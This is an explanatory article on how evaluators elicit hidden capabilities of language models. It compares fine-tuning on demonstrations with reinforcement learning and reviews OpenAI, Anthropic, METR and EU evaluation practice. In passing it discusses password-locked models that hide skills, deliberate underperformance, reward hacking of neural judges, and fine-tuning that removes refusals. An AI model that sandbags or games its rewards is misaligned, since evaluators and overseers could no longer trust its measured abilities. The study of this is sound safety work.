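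According to one explanation that the filter kept, the player's card doesn't match the card on the table, the opponent's bet suggests a strong hand, and a raise would mostly drive out weaker hands. The filter tends to reject explanations that only restate the recommended move. When Yang and colleagues picked explanations at random instead, the trained model played worse, so the filter does help.

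They compared three ways of training Qwen3-8B. One used the expert's moves alone. Another, expert iteration, let the model reason forwards and kept the attempts whose moves came closest to the expert's. The scores below measure how much a perfect opponent could exploit the model's play, so lower is better. The three-player game uses a related measure.

| Game (number of situations) | Moves only | Expert iteration | LeAct |
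|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, small (4,032) | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Leduc poker, medium (47,040) | 0.024 | 0.319 | 0.037 |
| Leduc poker, large (79,872) | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.092 |
| Liar's Dice (24,576) | 0.018 | 0.156 | 0.002 |
| Three-player Leduc (13,878) | 0.773 | 0.473 | 0.005 |

Training on moves alone worked best in the small poker game, where a model can memorise what to do in every situation. In the medium game, it did about as well as LeAct, given the spread between runs. Reasoning helped most when memorising no longer worked. In a test on card ranks absent from training, LeAct's play was about three times as close to the expert's as the moves-only model's, though still far from perfect.

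On a robot-stacking task, the benefit of LeAct depended on the number of attempts, as it did for DAIL. On a single attempt, the model placed an average of 35% of the blocks correctly after the LeAct rounds, down from 54% before them. With the best of 64 attempts on each task, it placed 89%, up from 82%.

None of the experts were people. In the stacking task they were frontier models, and frontier models also wrote the explanations that Qwen3-8B trained on before LeAct began. The method might work less well on logs from human experts, which contain mistakes and may depend on things the model doesn't know. A game solver's moves are close to perfect and depend only on what the player can see.

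### Training on the output alone

Evaluators could also train only on the expert's output, such as a finished program, and leave the model's reasoning out of the loss, which avoids having to rewrite the expert's reasoning. One version leaves the model's reasoning empty during training and lets it reason again during the test. This fits the earlier finding that some Qwen models lost less ability when trained this way.

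Another version lets the model write its own reasoning and then attaches the expert's output, which may not match that reasoning. For example, if the model plans to use a table of prime numbers but the expert's program doesn't use one, the training teaches the model to ignore its own plan.

In 2026, researchers tried both versions on gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model, and found that the second consistently lowered its mathematics score. The damage disappeared when they removed the examples in which the program contradicted the reasoning, and it grew when the model wrote more detailed plans. They then used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that made the supplied output more likely, much as LeAct does. This brought out nearly all of a hidden skill when the outputs came from the same model, but failed when they came from another one.

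The first version was the most promising of the three, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers had hidden the skill with an instruction to underperform, and the training worked largely by making the model worse at following instructions. Also, all the outputs came from models, so nobody has shown that this version recovers a skill from human work.

### The plan is still the expert's

Filling in the missing steps of the expert's approach gives *h*⁺. This rewriting can raise the best possible score on an imitation test from *m*(*h*) to *m*(*h*⁺), but a gap of *C* − *m*(*h*⁺) remains. In the invented example with ten large steps, that gap is zero because the model's thirty small steps are the expert's plan in more detail, so DAIL could in principle raise the 3% to 55%.

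Adding reasoning to a human demonstration wouldn't make it usable if the model's own plan were different. Given *x* + 1/*x* = 3, a model might find *x*³ + 1/*x*³ more reliably by first working out that *x*² + 1/*x*² = 7 and then calculating 3 × 7 − 3 = 18. The expert's solution would still begin by cubing, however much explanation was added. Adding reasoning to the logs of Lin and colleagues' professionals would explain why they gave up on the older server, but it wouldn't show the command-line route that ARTEMIS found.

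Wang and colleagues noticed that their computer-use model sometimes reopened a closed browser tab with a keyboard shortcut, which takes one step, and sometimes used the history menu, which takes many steps and gives it more chances to fail. If the people in the logs had always used the menu, adding careful reasoning to every click would still have trained the model towards the harder route.

### A higher score may reflect teaching

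A model that passes after training on rewritten demonstrations may have learned the skill from them. This is very likely for *OpenCUA*, which used tens of thousands of logs with reasoning written by a more capable model. It is less clear for DAIL, which used a few hundred solutions and had the model write the expansions itself. The same material did not help Llama, which lacked the background, and this suggests that the solutions were not enough to teach the skill by themselves. But Qwen had failed each of the 417 problems 32 times in a row, so their solutions could well have taught it some new techniques.

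### Reasons invented afterwards

A model that explains an action it has already seen may make up the reason. In the earlier server repair, a model that sees only the log might write that the error message points to the configuration file, when the person opened that file because they remembered last month's fault. The explanation reads well and leads to the right action, but it is false, and a model trained on it may open the same file whenever it sees that message.

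LeAct's filter wouldn't reliably catch this. It measures whether an explanation makes the expert's action easier to predict, and a false reason that names the right file does that very well. Even the sound poker explanation above ends with the advice to mostly fold and sometimes call, which repeats the description the model started from. Some of its score may come from that sentence rather than from the reasoning before it.

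An evaluator can ask human experts about their reasoning, which isn't possible with game solvers. An expert can read a sample of the reasoning added to their demonstrations, mark the reasons that were not theirs, and say what they actually knew. This takes much less time than writing out every step.

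## Does training a model on its own successful attempts remove the problem?

Training a model on its own successful attempts removes the pull towards human methods, because it rewards results regardless of how the model reached them. But it works only if the model sometimes succeeds and a checker can recognise success, and a higher score afterwards may partly reflect skills the model learned during the training.

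### Choosing between approaches by their results

In expert iteration, the simplest kind of outcome-based RL, the model attempts a set of problems, trains on its best-scoring attempts, and repeats the process. The training step uses the same loss as an imitation test and differs only in that the model wrote the examples itself.

To see why this matters, take the invented task that a model can do in ten large steps, with 3% success, or in thirty small ones, with 55% success. Suppose that at first the model uses the small steps in only 5% of its attempts. The large steps are tried far more often but rarely work, so each approach produces about half of the successes. If the model learns to copy that mix, it will use the small steps half the time in the next round. In general, if *w*(*s*) is the share of attempts that use approach *s*, and *m*(*s*) is that approach's success rate, the new share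 is

$$w'(s) = \frac{w(s)\,m(s)}{\sum_r w(r)\,m(r)}.$$

| Rounds of training | Attempts that use small steps | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 29% |
| 2 | 95% | 52% |

Nobody had to demonstrate small steps or know that they were better. Training on the expert's logs would have pushed the 5% towards zero. But the formula shows that an approach the model never tries stays at zero probability, however good it is.

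### A reasoning model trained without human solutions

AlphaGo Zero learned Go from its own games, and the Chinese company DeepSeek tried something similar with a language model. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe making DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a base model. They asked the model to write its reasoning and then its answer. They rewarded it for correct answers and for putting both parts between the right labels, but not for any particular way of reasoning.

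DeepSeek's researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. Their preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), argues that training on human examples keeps a model from finding "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". More concretely, it says that people's written answers often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn.

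The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. The training then compared each attempt's reward *r* with the rest of its group:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If 4 of the 16 are correct and the reward is 1 or 0, *A* is about +1.7 for each correct attempt and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If only one is correct, its *A* is about +3.9, so a rare success counts for more. Unlike in expert iteration, the model also learns from its failures, as long as at least one attempt in the group succeeded.

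During training, the model's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant. With majority voting, it reached 86.7%. It also began to write much longer answers in which it checked its work and tried alternatives. At one point, it suddenly started using "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step.

This is strong evidence that a model can learn to reason well without human demonstrations, but it doesn't measure a strategy gap, because the 15.6% was the model's score before this training, not the score of a copy trained on human solutions. The model had also been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a great deal of mathematics and programming, so it wasn't free of human influence. According to the preprint, some of the web pages in that text contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

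The training also ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. That makes about 5.3 million attempts, enough for a model to learn a lot that it didn't know before.

### Why DeepSeek brought examples back

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also weak at tasks its training hadn't covered, such as general writing. The researchers therefore trained the final model, DeepSeek-R1, with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples before applying RL.

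Those examples came mostly from R1-Zero's own attempts. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers kept attempts that had correct answers and a readable layout. People rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The researchers did this mainly to make a more pleasant product, and they acknowledge that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential that human habits would limit.

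Guo and colleagues report scores for each stage:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese maths olympiad | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, RL only | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% |
| R1 after the rewritten examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% |
| R1 after RL on reasoning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% |
| Final R1, after more fine-tuning and RL | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% |

An evaluator who stopped after training the model on the examples would have reported a score of 59% on the AIME, but RL then raised the model's score to 74%. The examples were about as good as demonstrations get, since they were correct, contained a lot of checking, and were derived from a model with the same base. Guo and colleagues attribute the low scores at that stage to the small number of examples.

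The final R1 still scored below R1-Zero on the olympiad and on science. The human-friendly style may have lowered its scores, since a reward for keeping to one language slightly reduced performance. But the two models' training differed in many other ways, so the table can't show how much the style mattered.

### When success is too rare to reinforce

If all 16 attempts at a question fail, each one's reward equals the group's mean, and DeepSeek's method has nothing to learn from. If a model succeeds with probability *p* per attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

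$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With *p* = 0.0001 and *n* = 1,000, the chance of at least one success is only about 10%. To raise it to 95%, an evaluator would need about 30,000 attempts. That may be affordable for short mathematics problems. On the Zero Energy hacking range, where the median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, that many attempts would cost about $5 million.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Davis and Recht that RL methods of this kind can't make progress if the starting model never produces a correct answer. This may be why RL on problems that the model had always failed helped so little in the DAIL experiments.

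One way around this is to practise on easier problems first. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of solving a long problem shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, and argues that RL on solvable problems makes each step more reliable until the model can solve longer ones. For example, a model that completes each of ten steps 40% of the time finishes about once in 10,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its reliability to 80% per step, it finishes about once in nine attempts, which gives RL on the full task plenty of successes to train on.

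This requires easier problems that use the same steps. It won't help much if one difficult step blocks the whole task and appears in none of the easier problems. Reinforcement learning also depends on the model making a real attempt at the task, because it can reinforce only what the model tries.

### When no program can mark the answer

Guo and colleagues trained a model on tasks whose answers a program could check. The program compared mathematical answers with the correct ones and ran code against tests. They left out mathematical proofs because, according to the preprint, proofs are hard to verify.

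They also did not use a neural network to judge the model's reasoning, because they had found that in large training runs a model learns to exploit such judges, a problem called reward hacking. If a judge tends to give higher scores to long, confident answers, for instance, training will reward length and confidence. They did use neural judges for helpfulness and other general qualities, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training with them risked reward hacking.

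Slow checks are a problem too. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing a change to a large piece of software takes so long, and R1 improved little on the company's earlier model at those tasks.

Capture-the-flag challenges suit RL because a program can instantly check whether the model found the hidden string. Many other skills that worry evaluators have no such check. If a specialist has to spend an hour judging each attempt, an evaluator might collect a few hundred judgments, but not millions. Human demonstrations remain useful for these tasks because training on them needs no scorer, although the evaluator still has to judge the model's final attempts.

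### Does RL reveal a skill or teach it?

An evaluator may want to know what a model could do before RL training, for example because its users can prompt it but can't change its weights. If RL raises the score from 16% to 78%, the evaluator needs to know how much of that ability the model already had.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model already has nearly all of its reasoning ability before outcome-based RL, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The paper compares several models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems,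 an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

An invented case with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The training made the model far more reliable on A, but the model lost its occasional success on B.

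With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand. From a set of school problems, they took the 25 that the untrained model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one attempt had sound reasoning. The same was true of 5 out of 6 very hard AIME problems, after they set aside an unclear case. They also found that the untrained model assigned reasonable probabilities to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that the untrained model could have written them.

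Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, let models solve problems they had previously failed to solve even with many attempts. If this holds generally, imitating a stronger demonstrator is more likely than RL to teach a model something new, so an evaluator should be more careful about crediting the original model with a pass that came from imitation.

Later work has disputed the claim about RL. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The model became able to solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve others, and these losses offset more of the gains as training continued. A fall in the total number of problems solved therefore doesn't prove that the model learned nothing. When the training updates came only from problems with no successes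 in eight attempts, the model's pass@256 rose above its original level on both problem sets compared.

Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, though. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256. RL may have made a very rare success common, and researchers could disagree about whether that counts as revealing a skill or teaching it.

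Several other papers try to work out when each side is right. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that RL helps when the model's most common answer is already correct and does harm when the correct answer appears but is not the most common. It recommends counting the problems that the original model could solve but the trained one can't. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats the conflicting results as two cases of one rule. By its analysis, the original model must overtake the trained one if training makes the model worse across the hardest problems, but need not otherwise.

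*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed models' outputs but not how they internally represented errors in arithmetic reasoning. This fits better with Yue and colleagues' view, though RL could still have changed other internal representations. The survey concludes that the effect depends on the model's starting point, and that RL mostly sharpens existing abilities but may produce new ones on problems just beyond the model's reach.

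If Yue and colleagues are right, a high score after RL shows that the model could already do the task at least occasionally. The score may also be too low, because training left the model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. An evaluator with a good checker could then skip the training and sample several hundred attempts from the original model. If the replies are right, some of the ability came from training, so a high score doesn't prove that the original model could do the task. In either case, a single attempt before training can badly understate what a model can do.

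Donoway and colleagues propose a way to measure how much a model learns from fine-tuning. Their measure, excess description length, records the loss on each example just before the model trains on it and subtracts the trained model's average loss on new examples:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right).$$

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples, and each model's loss per example falls from 1.0 to 0.2. The first model's loss drops to 0.2 after ten examples and stays there, so its total loss above that final level is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, so its total is about 1,000 × 0.4 = 400. Their scores before and after training could be identical, but the first model looks like it had a latent skill, while the second looks like it had to be taught. This measure needs a fixed set of examples with known answers,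 so it applies more directly to imitation than to RL, where the model keeps generating new attempts.

The distinction matters less to a developer who is about to publish a model's weights, since anyone can then train the model further.

### OpenAI's attempt to find the worst case

Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it used RL to estimate how dangerous further training could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

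They first used RL to stop the model refusing requests. For biology, they then trained it with a web browser on several sets of expert questions and on laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted mistakes. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. The model could also browse the web during these challenges, so they blocked every site they could find that had solutions, to stop it from earning rewards by copying them.

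The biology scores rose substantially on many tests, but mostly because the model stopped refusing and could use the browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols, despite extra training on that task. OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk, scored higher than the model on all but one of the company's own biology tests.

On hacking tasks, the training made little difference. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model in the comparison scored 0% unless it received hints.

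The researchers also tried imitation, fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful attempts by a forerunner of o3. In another version, they first had gpt-oss reword each message so that the examples would be closer to its own writing. Neither version made gpt-oss better at hacking. Unfamiliar wording was evidently not the main obstacle here, although the reworded logs still contained the other model's choice of commands.

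Wallace and colleagues think the real obstacles were general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks. The model managed its time badly, struggled with tools and gave up on promising ideas too soon. It had also been through extensive RL before these experiments, so OpenAI had probably already brought out most of the capability that RL easily could. An evaluator may gain little from more RL of the same kind on a model like this.

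Allowing more attempts would have helped, but slowly. The researchers estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. They note that that many attempts may be practical for someone working on an isolated copy of a system, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live one.

The study's "worst case" is still a lower bound on the model's ability. The study lists several reasons it may have missed some of that ability, including small training sets and simple scaffolds. Scaffolds that divide the work among several agents might have done better, as ARTEMIS later did with GPT-5. The study also did not compare human demonstrations with the model's own attempts, so it can't show how large the strategy gap was.

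METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reports adopting nine. One of the recommendations led to the training on faulty protocols. METR also asked for clear criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance but didn't share them, so outsiders can't tell how close the trained model came to reaching them.

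### Demonstrations first, then RL

Demonstrations can supply the first few successes, as they did for mathematics in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments with password-locked models. RL can then reinforce whichever approach works best.

How much demonstrations help depends on how often the model succeeds at the start. If they raise its success rate from 0.01% to 1%, then 1,000 attempts will produce an average of ten successes, where previously they would probably have produced none. DeepSeek's base model already solved about 16% of AIME problems per attempt, so it could learn from RL immediately. R1-Zero did about as well on that test as the final R1.

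Imitation can also reduce the range of approaches a model tries during RL. In the invented task with large and small steps, the model initially used small steps in 5% of its attempts, and two rounds of expert iteration raised this to 95%. Suppose training on the expert's logs had first reduced that 5% to 0.01%. A round of 640 attempts would then have only about a 6% chance of including even one that used small steps. RL would probably keep improving the expert's approach and never find the better one, like the student in the door game.

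To limit the damage from demonstrations, an evaluator can use only as many as it takes to produce some successes, and train on them lightly. If the original model sometimes succeeds without them, the evaluator can also run RL directly from that model and compare the results to see whether the demonstrations are holding performance back. Examples in a prompt can do harm too. Guo and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt consistently lowered DeepSeek-R1's performance, and they recommend describing the problem without examples.

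## What should an evaluator conclude and report?

A failed imitation test should make an evaluator less confident that a model has a skill, but how much less depends on why the model failed. To help find the reason, the evaluator can also measure how well the model learned to predict the demonstrations and how well it solves unrelated reasoning problems before and after training.

| Result | What it supports | What to do next |
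|---|---|---|
| The model passes. | Anyone with the same data and budget can get this performance from it. It may have learned the skill in training, and it may be capable of more. | Treat the score as a lower bound. |
| It fails, and its loss on the demonstrations stays high. | It could not follow the demonstrated approach after this training. It may still have a better approach. | Try other training settings, rewrite the demonstrations, and test other approaches. |
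| It fits the demonstrations but fails on new tasks. | It memorised them, or it gets into situations the experts never met, or the experts knew something it doesn't. | Add demonstrations, including some that start from the model's own mistakes, and check what the experts knew. |
| It fails, and its scores on unrelated reasoning tests also drop. | The training damaged its way of reasoning, so the score may be lower than it could have reached before. | Don't count the failure as evidence of inability. Train more lightly and test again. |

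A model can show several of the last three results at once.

To measure fit, an evaluator can keep some demonstrations out of the training set and calculate the loss on both groups. If the loss falls on the training demonstrations but not on the others, the model has mostly memorised. But the average loss can be low even when the model has missed an important step. Suppose a model has learned every part of a 300-token solution except one step that the expert took without explaining, and it gives the key token in that step a probability of 0.01. The loss on that token is 4.6, but this adds only 0.015 to the average. So it helps to look for single tokens whose loss stays high and ask an expert whether an explanation is missing there or other words would have done just as well.

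The unrelated tests help the evaluator tell whether a model that scores low on the target task lacks the skill or has lost its usual way of reasoning. If a little training on the model's own earlier outputs restores the unrelated scores, as it usually did in the off-model study, the evaluator can then rerun the target test.

### How much a failure should change the estimate

Call a model capable if it could do the task by some approach open to the people the evaluator is worried about. Let *c* be the evaluator's probability for this before the test, *f* the chance that a capable model fails the test, and *g* the chance that an incapable one does. After a failure, Bayes' rule gives

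$$P(\text{capable} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{c f}{c f + (1-c)\,g}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has a 50% chance of being capable before we see the result (*c*), and that an incapable model fails 95% of the time (*g*). The other 5% of incapable models pass because the training taught them the skill or because they were lucky. If the human approach suits the model, a capable model might fail only 10% of the time, so after a failure there is a 9.5% chance that the model is capable. If the human approach suits it badly and a capable model would fail 60% of the time, that chance is 39%.

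| How often a capable model would fail | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the human approach suits it) | 9.5% | 49% |
| 35% (the evaluator has no idea which) | 27% | 77% |
| 60% (the human approach suits it badly) | 39% | 85% |

The evaluator sees the same failure in all three rows. The difference comes from *f*, which the test doesn't measure. The last column is for a model that already does closely related tasks well, which gives the evaluator good reason to expect the skill. One failed imitation test on such a model shouldn't reassure anyone much.

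One way to estimate *f* is to test password-locked models, which researchers know have the skill, and count how often the test misses it. But the existing experiments contained almost no strategy gap, so they would underestimate *f* for a model that works differently from people.

### Choosing a second test

Suppose the evaluator, who now sees a 39% chance that the model is capable, trains the original model with RL, and it fails again. Of the models that failed the imitation test, perhaps 30% of the capable ones and 95% of the incapable ones would also fail this test. The second failure therefore lowers the chance that the model is capable to about 17%.

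A second imitation test would add much less, even with new demonstrations from different experts. A capable model that failed the first test because the human approach suits it badly will probably fail the second for the same reason. If such a model fails again 90% of the time, a second failure lowers the estimated probability that the model is capable only from 39% to 37%. An evaluator who treated the tests as independent would reuse the 60% failure rate from the first test and report 29%. Each further failure on the same kind of test would make this evaluator more confident that the model is incapable, while adding little evidence.

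The second test therefore needs to be one that a capable model would pass even if it had failed the first. The usual methods have different weaknesses:

| Method | Why a capable model might fail |
|---|---|
| Prompting with tools | Nobody found the right prompt or scaffold, or the model refused. |
| Imitating human demonstrations | It follows the experts' steps badly, or the training disturbed its reasoning. |
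| Imitating rewritten demonstrations | The experts' overall plan doesn't suit it. |
| RL | It never succeeds by chance, or no checker can recognise success. |

The two imitation methods share the experts' plan, so failing with both is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability than failing with one of them and with RL. All four methods can also share a fault. For example, if the token limit per attempt is too low, a model that needs long attempts will fail with every method. The evaluator should raise the limit for at least some tests and check whether the score keeps rising.

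### A procedure for testing and reporting

These points lead to the following procedure:

1. Divide the tasks into a practice set, for choosing methods and settings, and a test set.
2. Test the original model with good prompts, tools, a scaffold, several attempts and a generous token limit.
3. Train one copy on human demonstrations. Choose the training settings for these data, and repeat the training several times, because results can vary widely between runs.
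4. Train another copy on rewritten demonstrations.
5. Train the original model with RL if a checker exists. If it never succeeds, start instead from a copy that has seen a few demonstrations.
6. As a control, train a copy on the model's own outputs, with about the same number and length of examples as the human set.
7. Pick the best method on the practice set, run it on the test set, and report the score as a lower bound.

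The control, a copy of the model trained on its own outputs, helps show whether human data caused a poor result. If the control and the copy trained on human data both do worse than the original model, the evaluator should suspect the training settings. If only the copy trained on human data does worse, the demonstrations are the more likely cause. The control can be trained on outputs from easier problems if the model never solves the real ones. If it is trained on successful attempts at the task itself, this amounts to one round of expert iteration, and the control's score can count towards the best result.

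Steps 1 and 7 prevent luck from inflating the lower bound. Suppose four methods each have a true success rate of 20%, and an evaluator tries each on 50 tasks. If the chance errors are independent, the highest of the four scores will average about 26%. Choosing the best method on one set of tasks and measuring its success rate on another removes this bias.

The report should give the source of the demonstrations, how well each copy fitted its data, the token and training budgets, and the approaches nobody tried. In an invented example, the copy trained with RL solved 11 of 50 test tasks (22%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 35%), and its score was still rising at the limit of 10 million tokens. The copy trained on 400 expert logs solved three, its loss on unseen logs barely fell, and its score on unrelated mathematics dropped by 12 points. Nobody tried several agents working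 in parallel. If the report includes these details, readers can see that three out of 50 is poor evidence of inability and that 22% may be too low.

### The Claude 3 evaluation

Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3 shows how much the source of the demonstrations matters. *Model Card Claude 3* covers assessments of catastrophic risk that Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when its models need stronger safeguards. According to Greenblatt and colleagues, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

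Their criticism rests on the password-locked experiments, where training on a weaker model's demonstrations often left much of the hidden skill undiscovered. A failure by Claude 3 after such training is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Redwood's minimum bound guarantees performance only up to the level of the old model that supplied the demonstrations, but evaluators test a new model because it may be more dangerous than the old one.

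Demonstrations from human experts would probably have shown more skill than an earlier Claude's, but they would have been harder for Claude 3 to copy, because an earlier Claude is likely to write and reason much like Claude 3. Training one copy of the model on each kind of demonstration would have covered more possibilities than using either kind alone. The criticism applies only to the fine-tuning, so any evidence Anthropic gathered by prompting the model or giving it tools has to be judged separately.

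### What companies have reported since

By 2024, as Greenblatt and colleagues noted, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all planned to use fine-tuning to elicit capabilities in their evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's comparison from November 2025 shows what they reported for three models of that year, all of which have since had successors. The main methods were:

- For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic revised its prompts after studying failures, gave the model five attempts at long virology questions, and had its hacking scaffold summarise progress automatically.
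- For GPT-5, OpenAI allowed repeated attempts and gave the model tools in hacking tests. It also used scaffolds, prompting and extra training such as removing refusals, but its system card doesn't specify which evaluations used scaffolds, prompting or extra training.
- For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests. In tests of AI research, it used either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours.

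The two options for Gemini 2.5 Pro both add up to about 32 hours. Comparing them shows whether a model does better with many short attempts or a few long ones, which is one way a model's best approach may differ from a person's. None of the methods compared tests whether human demonstrations suit a model less well than other training data.

The gap in GPT-5's system card makes failures harder to interpret. If a model scores badly on a hacking test, a reader needs to know whether that test used a strong scaffold or extra training, and a list of methods used somewhere in the evaluation doesn't provide that information.

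OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss came closest to the procedure above because it combined RL, imitation of another model and reworded examples, but it didn't include a comparison with human demonstrations.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 provides for published Risk Reports, with sensitive details removed, and aims to have credible outside experts review them. These reports would be a natural place to disclose where the demonstrations came from and which approaches the evaluator did not try. If a redacted version omits this information, outside reviewers could ask for it.

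### Guidance that comes closest to the problem

METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines list "using approaches that would be easy for humans rather than easy for LLM agents" among the ways an agent can fail. The examples include working through a sum in words when the agent could run code, writing a whole program before testing any of it, and using a graphical program instead of typing commands.

METR sorts failures into three kinds and treats each differently:

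- **Spurious failures** have a simple fix that works on nearly any task, such as correcting a bug or training away refusals. The evaluator should fix them all, even if they first appear during the final test.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as a mistake about a difficult technical idea. The evaluator tries to reduce them on practice tasks but lets them count in the final test.
- **Tradeoffs** are easy to correct for one task, but the correction may do harm on others. The evaluator can either fix them during the final test or work on them beforehand and count those that remain.

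METR puts human-like approaches among the tradeoffs. For example, if an agent gives up on a server because a browser won't open its page, an evaluator could rerun the test with the agent using the command line. But telling the agent never to use a browser might cause failures on other tasks. Under these guidelines, a failure caused by an unsuitable approach counts against the model only after some effort to correct it.

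The list treats the unsuitable approach as a habit of the agent, but training on human records could create that habit. An evaluator who follows METR's guidelines should read the attempts of a copy trained on human demonstrations and compare them with the original model's. If the copy has started to do arithmetic in words or avoid running code, the demonstrations may have caused its failures.

Under METR's guidelines, a task is also faulty if people found it easy because they relied on a fact that the agent couldn't know. An evaluator would have to supply that fact or treat the agent's failure as spurious, as in the example of the teacher who knew which door to open.

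METR recommends checking the whole evaluation procedure on a model whose abilities are roughly known, and suggests a password-locked model as a further test. It says evaluators should then read every unsuccessful attempt, describe why it failed, and state that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. Ideally, another team would later try to beat their score. METR calls these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as it expects.

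The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the institute announced in July 2025 for its own researchers. The techniques in the post include tools, scaffolds, prompts that encourage a model to split up a task, choosing the best of several responses, and having copies of the model criticise one another. Several of these would help a model find its own approach. The post reports research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

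The checklist includes establishing a baseline, running a pilot study and reporting negative results as well as positive ones. Reporting negative results is especially useful here because later evaluators can see which approaches have already failed. The post doesn't cover fine-tuning on human demonstrations.

### What the European Union's code requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for more than a token attempt at elicitation. Its rules for the most advanced models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, list fine-tuning as one way to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities. The rules don't specify where the training examples should come from, and the Code never mentions demonstrations.

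If a company fine-tunes a model on experts' records, knows that the records suit the model badly, and tries nothing else, it would be hard to argue that it has minimised the risk of underestimation, even though it could claim to have used one of the listed techniques. The Code also requires evaluators to match the elicitation abilities of the relevant bad actors. Those actors have no reason to make a model work like a human expert if another approach succeeds more often, so an evaluator who tests only the human approach does not match what they could do.

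Other parts of the Code would help evaluators find the problem. Evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, which may include its chains of thought and raw probabilities. Evaluators would need the probabilities to measure how well a model fits demonstrations. The Code also requires enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that might lower the scores. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

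Independent evaluators must usually test the model too. A company may go without them if its model is about as safe as one already judged acceptable, or safer, or if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can meet their legal obligations in other ways, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says its AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may issue further guidance. Either would be a chance to require evaluators to report where their demonstrations came from and how well the model fitted them.

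### Arguing that a model lacks a skill

Critics can always object that an approach nobody tried might have revealed more ability. This objection is valid, and more testing can't fully answer it. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have found hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release.

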